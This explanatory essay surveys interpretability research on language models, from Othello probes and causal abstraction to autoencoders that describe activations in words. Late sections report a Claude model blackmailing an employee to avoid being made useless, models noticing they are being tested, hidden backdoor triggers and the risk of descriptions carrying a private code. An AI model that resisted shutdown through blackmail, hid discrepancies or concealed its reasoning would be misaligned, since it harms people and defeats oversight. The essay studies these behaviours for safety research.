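Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board accurately when it labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Earlier probes had labelled them black or white. At the best layer, the new probe got 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with 75 per cent for black and white.

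The toy example shows how one coding can be easy to read and the other hard. For a filled square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and let t be 1 if that player is black. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Even if a linear probe could read m and t separately, it couldn't combine them to get the disc's colour. The nonlinear probes could, so they may have computed part of what they appeared to find in the network.

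Linear probes on an untrained network are a weaker baseline in this study than they look, because they scored only 34 to 37 per cent, less than always answering "empty" would score. A better comparison is a method that ignores the network and picks the most common state of each square at each point in a game, which scored 61.8 per cent. Probes on the trained network still score far higher.

A linear probe also makes editing much simpler. Its weights for "mine" at a given square define a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. Adding a multiple of this list to the activation at every layer turns a disc from "yours" to "mine". Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the older method. Moving the activation in the "empty" direction removed a disc from the board, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

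However, the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the correct board to appear in an earlier layer than the correct move predictions. From about the thirtieth move of the game, the predictions sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about what surrounds a square may be enough to predict them. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these endgames, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

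### Further work on Othello

The result has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once. In one pairing, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The researchers compared the directions that probes had found for the two versions, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. The similarity was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.98 after they applied the single rotation that best lined up one set of directions with the other. The same procedure gives 0.68 for two random sets of directions. They also rotated activations from ordinary games and let the network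 continue, and it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that found weaknesses in the network trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, this network could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Probes also read the board less accurately from this network than from the one trained on random games, which didn't treat identical boards differently in this way.

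Cao and colleagues looked for signs of the rules in the network trained on random games. Linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also told apart three kinds of illegal move: those to an occupied square, those that trapped nothing and those that only the other player could have made. The researchers then tried a method that needs no labels, based on how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it identified the illegal one about 68 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent after a further processing step, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They had not yet tested whether changing these features would make the network break a rule.

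The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the original experiment as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the network acquired a representation of the board during training and that its predictions depend on it. The experiment doesn't show that the trained network could acquire new representations, for example by discovering the rules of a different game.

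It is also unclear what the network's "world" is. A computer program generated the random games, so no physical board was involved. The states track a position that follows from the rules, and we might say they are about that position in the way a calculation can be about a number.

### Swapping values between runs

The method of *causal abstraction* tests a whole proposed procedure step by step, rather than a single internal state as the Othello edits did. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first works out S = a + b and then adds c, and that certain units in a middle layer hold S.

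To test this, we run the network on 2, 3 and 4, and it answers 9. We run it again on 6, 1 and 5, and it answers 12. Then we repeat the first run, but replace the numbers in those units with the ones they had in the second run. If the proposal is right, S is now 7 instead of 5, and the network should answer 7 + 4 = 11. Other proposals about the units predict other answers:

| What the units hold | Answer after the swap |
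|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| c | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| The final total | 12 |
| a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |

A single answer of 11 could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of runs and count how often the network gives the answer the proposal predicts. A pair is useless if S has the same value in both runs, because the swap should then change nothing. For example, if the second run had begun with 4 and 1, S would have been 5 in both runs.

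Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level procedure. On the left, we make a change i to the network, run the network, and use the mapping τ to translate its state into the procedure's terms. On the right, we use the mapping ω to translate the change into those terms, then run the procedure with the translated change. The network implements the procedure if the two results match for every permitted change.

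Real networks rarely dedicate units to a single value like S. Suppose two units hold u = S + 3c and v = S − c, and the network answers with half their sum, which is S + c. In the first run S is 5 and c is 4, so u is 17 and v is 1. In the second run S is 7 and c is 5, so u is 22 and v is 2. Replacing only S in the first run with its value from the second should give 7 + 4 = 11, but replacing u alone gives 11.5 and replacing v alone gives 9.5. Since S equals (u + 3v)/4 and c equals (u − v)/4, we can change S to 7 and keep c at 4 by setting u to 19 and v to 3, which gives the predicted answer of 11.

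Geiger and others found something similar in a network they had trained to detect whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or both were mismatched. The obvious procedure is to check each pair for a match and then compare the results. The researchers couldn't find any group of units that held the result for one pair. But when they rotated the layer's numbers, so that each new number was a linear combination of the old ones, they found both results, and swapping these between runs had the predicted effects.

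### Information, use and error

Geiger and colleagues connect these tests with three conditions for a state to represent something in a given task. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to do the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. In the addition network, the combination (u + 3v)/4 meets the first condition because it equals a + b, and the second because changing it changes the answer. It meets the third because it can be wrong. If a and b are 2 and 3 and we set the combination to 7, it misrepresents their sum and makes the network's answer wrong.

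We introduced that error ourselves, and errors that arise naturally are harder to account for. Suppose the network always adds a and b correctly except when both are 9, when the state that should stand for 18 takes the value for 17. We can say that the state misrepresents the sum only if we describe the network's procedure as addition. But the procedure "add a and b, except that two nines make 17" describes the network perfectly, and on that description it has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem applied to procedures instead of causes.

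Geiger and colleagues accept that the network can be said to make errors only if we prefer the less accurate description of it. They give reasons to prefer that description, such as that it is simpler and that simple procedures tend to predict new cases better. If a larger system also treats the network's answer as a mistake and corrects it, ordinary addition becomes the standard the network is moving towards. This last reason resembles the appeal to function in teleosemantics.

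Their account also assumes that the network's inputs and outputs already have content. A state that depends on whether two inputs match can stand for sameness of expression if the inputs stand for faces, but in the same network it would stand for sameness of shape if the inputs stood for shapes. Swapping values can therefore show what a state does with its inputs, but not what the inputs are about.

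### What counts as a world model?

People often describe results like the Othello experiment by saying that a network has a "world model", without agreeing on what that means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition. Take a network that processes weather reports. Let w be the state of the weather one night, α (alpha) the process by which people observe it and write reports, and f₁ the calculation up to some layer of the network. Then the layer contains a model of, say, the night's lowest temperature if there is a simple function g that reads it off:

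φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ(w) is the lowest temperature itself. The route directly from the weather and the route through the reports and the network must give at least approximately the same result.

Both φ and g have to be simple. If any function were allowed, we could satisfy the definition trivially by choosing g first and defining φ as whatever g outputs. Newman made much the same objection to theories of pure structure. In practice, g is often a linear probe, and φ is something people can describe and check.

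The definition counts a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world's geography. Researchers have found such maps inside language models, but this alone does not show that the models do more than pass them on. In the Othello network, a linear function can determine which squares are filled from the list of moves, so if the test uses linear functions, only the colours of the discs could count as learned.

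A model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative has to contain that information somewhere, so finding it there isn't surprising.

Lastly, a model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. In 2017, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they held the unit at -1 and positive text when they held it at 1. The unit determined the tone but not the exact characters.

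Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately set a low standard for what counts as a world model. Their definition covers the state of the world but not what would happen if someone acted on it, which engineers often include in the term. Good performance is still not enough to meet the standard. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of every possible sequence of moves, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game.

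### Mappings that fit anything

Causal abstraction needs similar restrictions, because swapping values is a convincing test only if the mapping between the network and the procedure is fairly simple. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the test is trivial without such limits. As Geiger and colleagues summarise the result, for any procedure, some mapping will make a network count as implementing it, provided the network gives the right answers, is large enough to hold the procedure, and roughly keeps different inputs distinct from layer to layer.

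The addition network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone proposes that it adds b and c first, then a. In the swap between 2, 3, 4 and 6, 1, 5, this proposal predicts an answer of 2 + (1 + 5) = 8. At an early layer, where the network hasn't yet added anything, a mapping can read all three inputs, work out that the layer should be in the state for 2, 1 and 5, and put it in that state. The network then answers 8, as predicted. The same layer would also pass the test for adding a and b first, if the mapping put it in the state for 6, 1 and 4. The layer passes both tests because of computation done in the mapping, much as the strong probe succeeded because of its own computation.

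Restricting the mapping to linear combinations wouldn't help in this example, because sums are linear. It does help with steps like deciding whether two shapes match, which no linear combination of the inputs can do. If a linear mapping recovers the result from a layer, the network must have made the comparison.

Geiger and colleagues report that Sutter's team had great difficulty finding some of these complex mappings, even though the proof guaranteed that they existed. But the team did find others. One test used sentences like "After Anna and Ben left, Ben wrote to", where the next word should be "Anna". With flexible mappings, even language models with random weights, which can't do this task, appeared to follow the proposed procedure in 100 per cent of swaps.

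This is a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock. Chalmers hoped to block that argument by requiring a system to have many parts that affect one another in the right way, but the network in Sutter's proof has such parts. Geiger and colleagues accept the result and are willing to say that the network implements all these procedures, because each mapping gives someone the promised control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such claim explains something.

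Researchers want an explanation to predict behaviour in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the obvious procedure, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If a network has a state that tracks whether a price lies between two limits, we can check whether it still does so when the prices are in Turkish lira. Studies that used only linear mappings have found that this kind of check helps predict which new questions a language model will get right. A mapping built case by case to fit the old examples gives us no basis for predicting new ones.

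A method restricted to linear representations can miss information that some networks store in other ways. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, but they expected the right restriction to differ between kinds of systems.

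### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divided the salmon into 8,064 small volumes. For each one, the researchers tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods, using a threshold that noise would pass one time in a thousand. Sixteen volumes passed, some of them in the salmon's brain. With that many tests, noise alone would produce about eight passes on average. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no volumes passed. Many published studies of living people at the time had not made this correction.

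In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues took up the example and argued that probes, causal tests and other tools can all produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Earlier that year, Heap and colleagues had reported such a case with *sparse autoencoders*, which break down each activation into a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often describe these items in words and then use an automatic test to score how well the descriptions fit. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained language models and models with random weights.

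The salmon's result was noise, but the random networks' results reflect real regularities in the text. A random network responds to the word "frost" in much the same way each time, so a tool that looks for regularities can find an item that goes with "frost". In the Othello study, the probes on the untrained network even produced a jumbled version of the board's grid.

Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and testing it against clear alternatives. For claims about what a network has learned, a natural alternative is the same network with random weights. The Othello result passes this test easily, since nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares on the trained network and 25.4 per cent on the random one. The descriptions that Heap and colleagues scored do not pass, at least on the automatic measure, although a description can still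 be accurate when trained and random networks score similarly.

Passing the test shows that training made a difference, which matters more for some theories of content than for others. A random network's response to "frost" carries natural information about whether the word has occurred, and by Scarantino's definition it may also carry some information about the weather. But training hasn't selected that response for anything, so on a theory like Coelho Mollo and Millière's it isn't about frost, even if a trained network has a state that responds to exactly the same words.

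## Can an internal state be translated into words?

Researchers who train a probe choose in advance what it will detect, such as the colour of a disc, so it can't reveal something in the network that nobody has thought of. With other methods, researchers start from the activations and try to put whatever they contain into words.

### Splitting activations into features

Researchers first hoped to find units with one meaning each, such as a unit active only for cats. *The Story So Far*, a guide to these methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how they turned to the idea that a network stores each concept as a pattern across several units. A network can then store more concepts than it has units. Four units make six pairs, for example, so they could store six concepts, one per pair.

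A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover such patterns. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, which are never negative and are mostly zero. It then rebuilds the activation from learned patterns of fixed length, d₁, d₂ and so on:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the rebuilding error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second part penalises the use of many patterns at once, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call each pattern a *feature*.

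Suppose that in a network with four units, "frost" is the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and "piano" is (0, 0, 1, 1). The activation (2, 2, 0, 0) is "frost" alone, at strength 2. But (1, 1, 1, 1) could be "frost" plus "piano", or (1, 0, 1, 0) plus (0, 1, 0, 1), which might stand for "bread" and "debt". Both rebuild the activation perfectly and have the same penalty, so the formula doesn't favor either. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which makes exact ties less likely, but training still rewards only short, accurate reconstructions.

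The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature was most active, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. In October 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that this method had produced many understandable features from a very small language model. One of them seemed to stand for God. The following year, researchers extracted over 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, Rwanda and sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*.

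Confidence in the labels fell in 2024 and 2025. *The Story So Far* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that features which had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion. Such mistakes are easy to make when labelling from the strongest examples. If the twenty passages that activate a feature most are all about frost, "frost" looks like a good label, even if most of the thousands of passages that activate it weakly are about broken glass. Autoencoders also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Labels for trained and random networks received similar scores, which added to the doubts.

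### Cats, cars and V shapes

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that single units are much easier to understand than most researchers had concluded. He had helped to establish the older view. One of its standard examples was a unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit. Cammarata now thinks the unit detects V shapes.

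This is the disjunction problem again, because "cat or car" and "V shape" both fit the original pictures. But they predict different responses to other pictures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" fits these results better.

Cammarata thinks many of the remaining mixtures arise when a unit's meaning branches out during training. One unit in a language model came to respond to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions of each unit's activity) have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He couldn't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

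In 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. He now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its units have one main meaning. Sampling error would usually be no more than about 4 percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is how strict his standard for "one main meaning" is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures don't measure the same thing.

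Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting networks at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also worries that understanding part of what a unit does won't guarantee a complete picture, since a unit that looks harmless could combine with others to contribute to something harmful. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper supporting it had not yet appeared when these reports came out.

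### Rebuilding an activation from a paragraph

A feature's label is only a word or phrase that someone adds after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that makes the description part of training. The method uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and is trained to reproduce the original activation.

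The copies can't do this at first. The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write summaries of many texts. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of its text, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary.

They then trained the two models together, without any further summaries. For each activation h, the verbaliser writes a description z, and the reconstructor produces an activation R(z) from it. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error ‖h − R(z)‖² directly, while the verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

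To measure success, the researchers compare the average error with what they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error from the descriptions)/(average error from guessing)

For example, if guessing gives an average error of 0.5 and the descriptions give 0.15, the score is 0.7. The actual scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the joint training.

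The descriptions also became more informative about facts that the researchers could check, though some gains were small. On one task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of these tasks, so the tasks are mainly useful for comparing verbalisers.

### Checking the descriptions

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, descriptions of the model's internal state mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The descriptions had led them to a mistake that they could confirm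 independently.

In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer, also found signs of this earlier calculation and estimated that it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

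The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

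A mouse rhyme might only show that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number, but its instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edited text didn't name the number to give, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

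Many of the details in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim tended to harm the rebuilt activation more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate.

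Anyone can make these checks by comparing claims about the text with the original, but that method can't check a claim about what the model suspects.

### Could the two models share a private code?

A good rebuilding score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that the description means what it seems to mean. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "steam" in place of "frost" and "frost" in place of "steam". If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, it would rebuild every activation equally well.

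The same is true of any reversible rule for rewriting texts. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and π (pi) such a rule. If a new verbaliser V′ applies π to everything V writes, and a new reconstructor R′ reverses π before it starts, then

R′(V′(h)) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilding error is the same for every activation, although people would read the descriptions quite differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rebuilding error does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely on the initial summaries to start the verbaliser off in ordinary English, and on a penalty to discourage it from drifting away. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as their scores improved.

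The researchers tested for hidden codes by shuffling the parts of a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information can't be in the exact wording or order. But this test wouldn't detect the frost and steam swap, because the French words would be swapped too. Better evidence against such a code comes from checking the description against the original text and from experiments like the one with rewards.

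The summaries may also have influenced how the model is described. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries with instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the text, which the researchers say introduced unknown biases. If a description uses the language of expecting or suspecting, that wording may come partly from how the verbaliser learned to write.

Even without a private code, we can't determine what a state is about by rebuilding it from a description. Someone who knows a thermograph's calibration could redraw its line from a detailed description of either the pen's movements or the coil's temperatures, so we couldn't tell from an accurate copy which of the two the original line was about.

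The verbaliser is a large language model, so its description might also include its own inferences. For example, it could infer that a text is a safety test from an activation that contains only clues to this. A linear probe is less able to make such inferences. On the other hand, a network may contain information that neither it nor its copies can express in words. Researchers have trained models to change their behaviour in response to a hidden trigger, and such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

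### "War" is not yet a belief

Suppose a feature labelled "war" is active in a language model. The model might be treating it as a fact that a war is happening, answering a question about a novel or planning how to win a game. David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we need to know which of these the model is doing. He proposes describing AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot.

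Translating an internal state into words takes more than a list of active concepts. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same concepts but express different *propositions*, or claims that can be true or false. A person can also have different attitudes toward the same proposition, such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it is.

A feature's label can correctly identify its subject without showing how the model uses the feature. According to *The Story So Far*, Anthropic found that features for security risks were active when its model Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions on a computer. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive. The guide explains that the model had been using them in judgements like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

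Chalmers proposes the goal of *thought logging*, which means recording an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that moving its queen to a certain square will win, and then adopts the goal of making that move. A complete log would be impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but researchers could try to log those that are currently active. The Decoder reports that Chalmers thinks probes can find some complete propositions, such as "there is a black disc on this square", but so far only for belief-like attitudes. He thinks sparse autoencoders could help to log concepts.

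*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, suggests four conditions for calling an internal state a representation of belief. The table adds examples of how a state could meet any one condition without being a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | How something else could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually distinguishes true claims from false ones on subjects the model should know about | It tracks which claims people write most often |
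| Coherence | The values for related claims fit together | It tracks whether a sentence contains "not" |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state works across different subjects | It tracks a confident tone in every subject |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to do | It only makes the model more likely to write "yes" |

The case of "not" shows how weak coherence is by itself. If p is the probability that a model gives to a claim, coherence requires

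p(frost) + p(no frost) = 1

A probe could output 0 for every sentence containing "not" and 1 for every other sentence. Its outputs for "There was frost" and "There was not frost" would sum to 1, as coherence requires, and so would its outputs for every other such pair, regardless of which sentence was true. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to be approximately coherent, so they also require accuracy and use. Uniformity helps because researchers can use a state that works the same way across many subjects to find out what a model believes about new ones. They admit that requiring uniformity departs from some common accounts of belief, on which a person needn't have any single type of internal state for believing things.

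We can apply these conditions to a model's apparent belief that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged a response as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned one. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They flagged fewer responses when they made the questions more realistic, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable.

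These results provide some evidence of accuracy and, because they come from several kinds of evaluation, of uniformity. Anthropic also found that suppressing similar states in Mythos Preview modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, which is some evidence of use. But none of these experiments tests coherence, for example by checking whether signs of "this is a test" weaken as signs of "this is a real user" strengthen.

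The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. If each description had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, about 39 per cent of responses would have at least one such mention among their 50 descriptions. The method can also miss awareness. On one evaluation, the model's responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did, partly because the randomly chosen words rarely came from the short passages containing those mentions.

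### Words that a state is ready to produce

Another method, from Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, starts from what a state tends to make the model say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A small change to an activation h at some layer ℓ affects the activations at the final layer, and these determine how likely the model is to produce each word. The researchers calculate this effect for the current word and all later ones, and average it over a thousand pieces of text:

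J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

The fraction stands for a large table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number at layer ℓ changes slightly. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging matters because a connection may hold in only one context. In a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, a state for "enemy" might make the word "France" more likely, but it wouldn't in most other texts.

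When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed words like "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" at the intermediate layers. If someone asks the model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens shows "France", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced this state with the one for "China", the model answered as if the tower were in China.

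Gurnee and colleagues call the states that the lens can pick out the *J-space*. When the researchers blocked these states, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the *global workspace* in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a limited store that many parts of the brain can use. The states' role in reasoning is a discovery, because the definition of the J-space doesn't guarantee it. The model's ability to report the states follows from the definition, since the researchers chose states that the model could put into words.

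The labels also avoid a problem with sparse autoencoders, where someone has to guess what a feature's strongest examples have in common. The lens labels a state with the word that the state makes more likely. But a state that makes a model more likely to say "shiver" might be about frost, fear or illness. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its results were mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

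### Asking the model

Asking a model about its internal states would be simpler, but it could give a plausible answer without detecting anything, because models learn from a great deal of writing in which people describe their thoughts. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can detect their internal states by planting known ones. He found the pattern of activity that went with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought and what the thought was about.

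Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported and named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything. In successful trials, it said it noticed something before it wrote the concept's name, so it couldn't have worked this out by reading its own answer.

A positive report is therefore much more informative than a denial. Suppose the researchers plant a concept in half of the trials. The model makes no report in 80 per cent of the trials with a planted concept and in all of the others. After a denial, the probability that there was a planted concept is

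0.8/(0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.44

which is only slightly lower than the original 0.5. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 3 per cent, which 100 trials can't easily exclude, a positive report would raise the probability to about 0.87.

Lindsey's experiment is more convincing evidence that a model can notice its own internal states than the experiments with the J-space are. In both, the model names concepts that researchers plant in it. But J-space states are, by definition, the ones that make the model more likely to say the corresponding words. If researchers plant the state for "France" and the model says that it is thinking about France, the state may simply have made it more likely to say that word, without the model noticing anything about itself. A state that only had this effect wouldn't obviously make the model say that it had noticed an unusual thought, as it did in Lindsey's experiment.

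The verbaliser provides another way to check a model's reports. If we ask a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test, it can reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed, or it might answer dishonestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbaliser may be less affected by both problems, because it receives only one activation and is rewarded for describing it fully. However, it begins as a copy of the model it describes, which is a drawback if we have reason to distrust that model.

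### Representing fear and being afraid

A thermograph's line can represent a hot afternoon without being hot. Similarly, a model that reads a story about a hunted deer may have a state that tracks how frightened the deer is, even if the model isn't frightened. If researchers find a direction in a network that reliably separates painful scenes from pleasant ones, they have found a representation of the pain described in the text, which could be highly accurate without anything being in pain.

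Anthropic's researchers have found states that seem connected with a model's own situation as well as with characters in a text. In one experiment, they led a Claude model to believe that an employee was about to make it useless, and let it find emails showing that he was having an affair. According to *The Story So Far*, a pattern the researchers had labelled "desperation" became stronger as the deadline approached, and the model eventually blackmailed the employee. Strengthening this pattern made blackmail more likely, while strengthening a pattern for "calm" made the model more likely to accept being made useless.

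These patterns do more than track a subject, because they affect what the model does in some of the ways that desperation and calm affect people. That is a reason to say the model was in a state that works somewhat like desperation. But a language model also has to keep track of the emotions of any character whose words it writes, so that a character doesn't say "I hate you!" in a tender love scene, for example. The pattern could be tracking the desperation of the assistant as a character in the conversation. Even if the state belongs to the model itself, its effects on behaviour don't show that being in it feels like anything.

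Gurnee and colleagues make a similar distinction. They study *access consciousness*, which means that information is available for reasoning and report, and take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, concludes that their results do not show whether Claude has experiences.

People who accept the global workspace theory would want evidence of several features that the researchers didn't find or couldn't confirm:

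| In the brain, according to the theory | In the language model |
|---|---|
| Many processes can read a small shared store | Many parts of the network can read the J-space, in a middle band of layers |
| Separate specialised processors compete to use the store | No obviously separate processors |
| Signals travel back and forth between the store and the processors | Signals pass through the layers in one direction |
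| Information enters in a sudden, competitive "ignition" | Some competition, but no clear evidence of ignition |

Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds, and that the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their queries. To look for ignition in people, they have shown images so briefly that viewers notice them only some of the time. When viewers notice an image, activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain and lasts for a while. Researchers could look for a similar jump in a model by gradually strengthening a planted concept and checking whether its effects spread smoothly or all at once.

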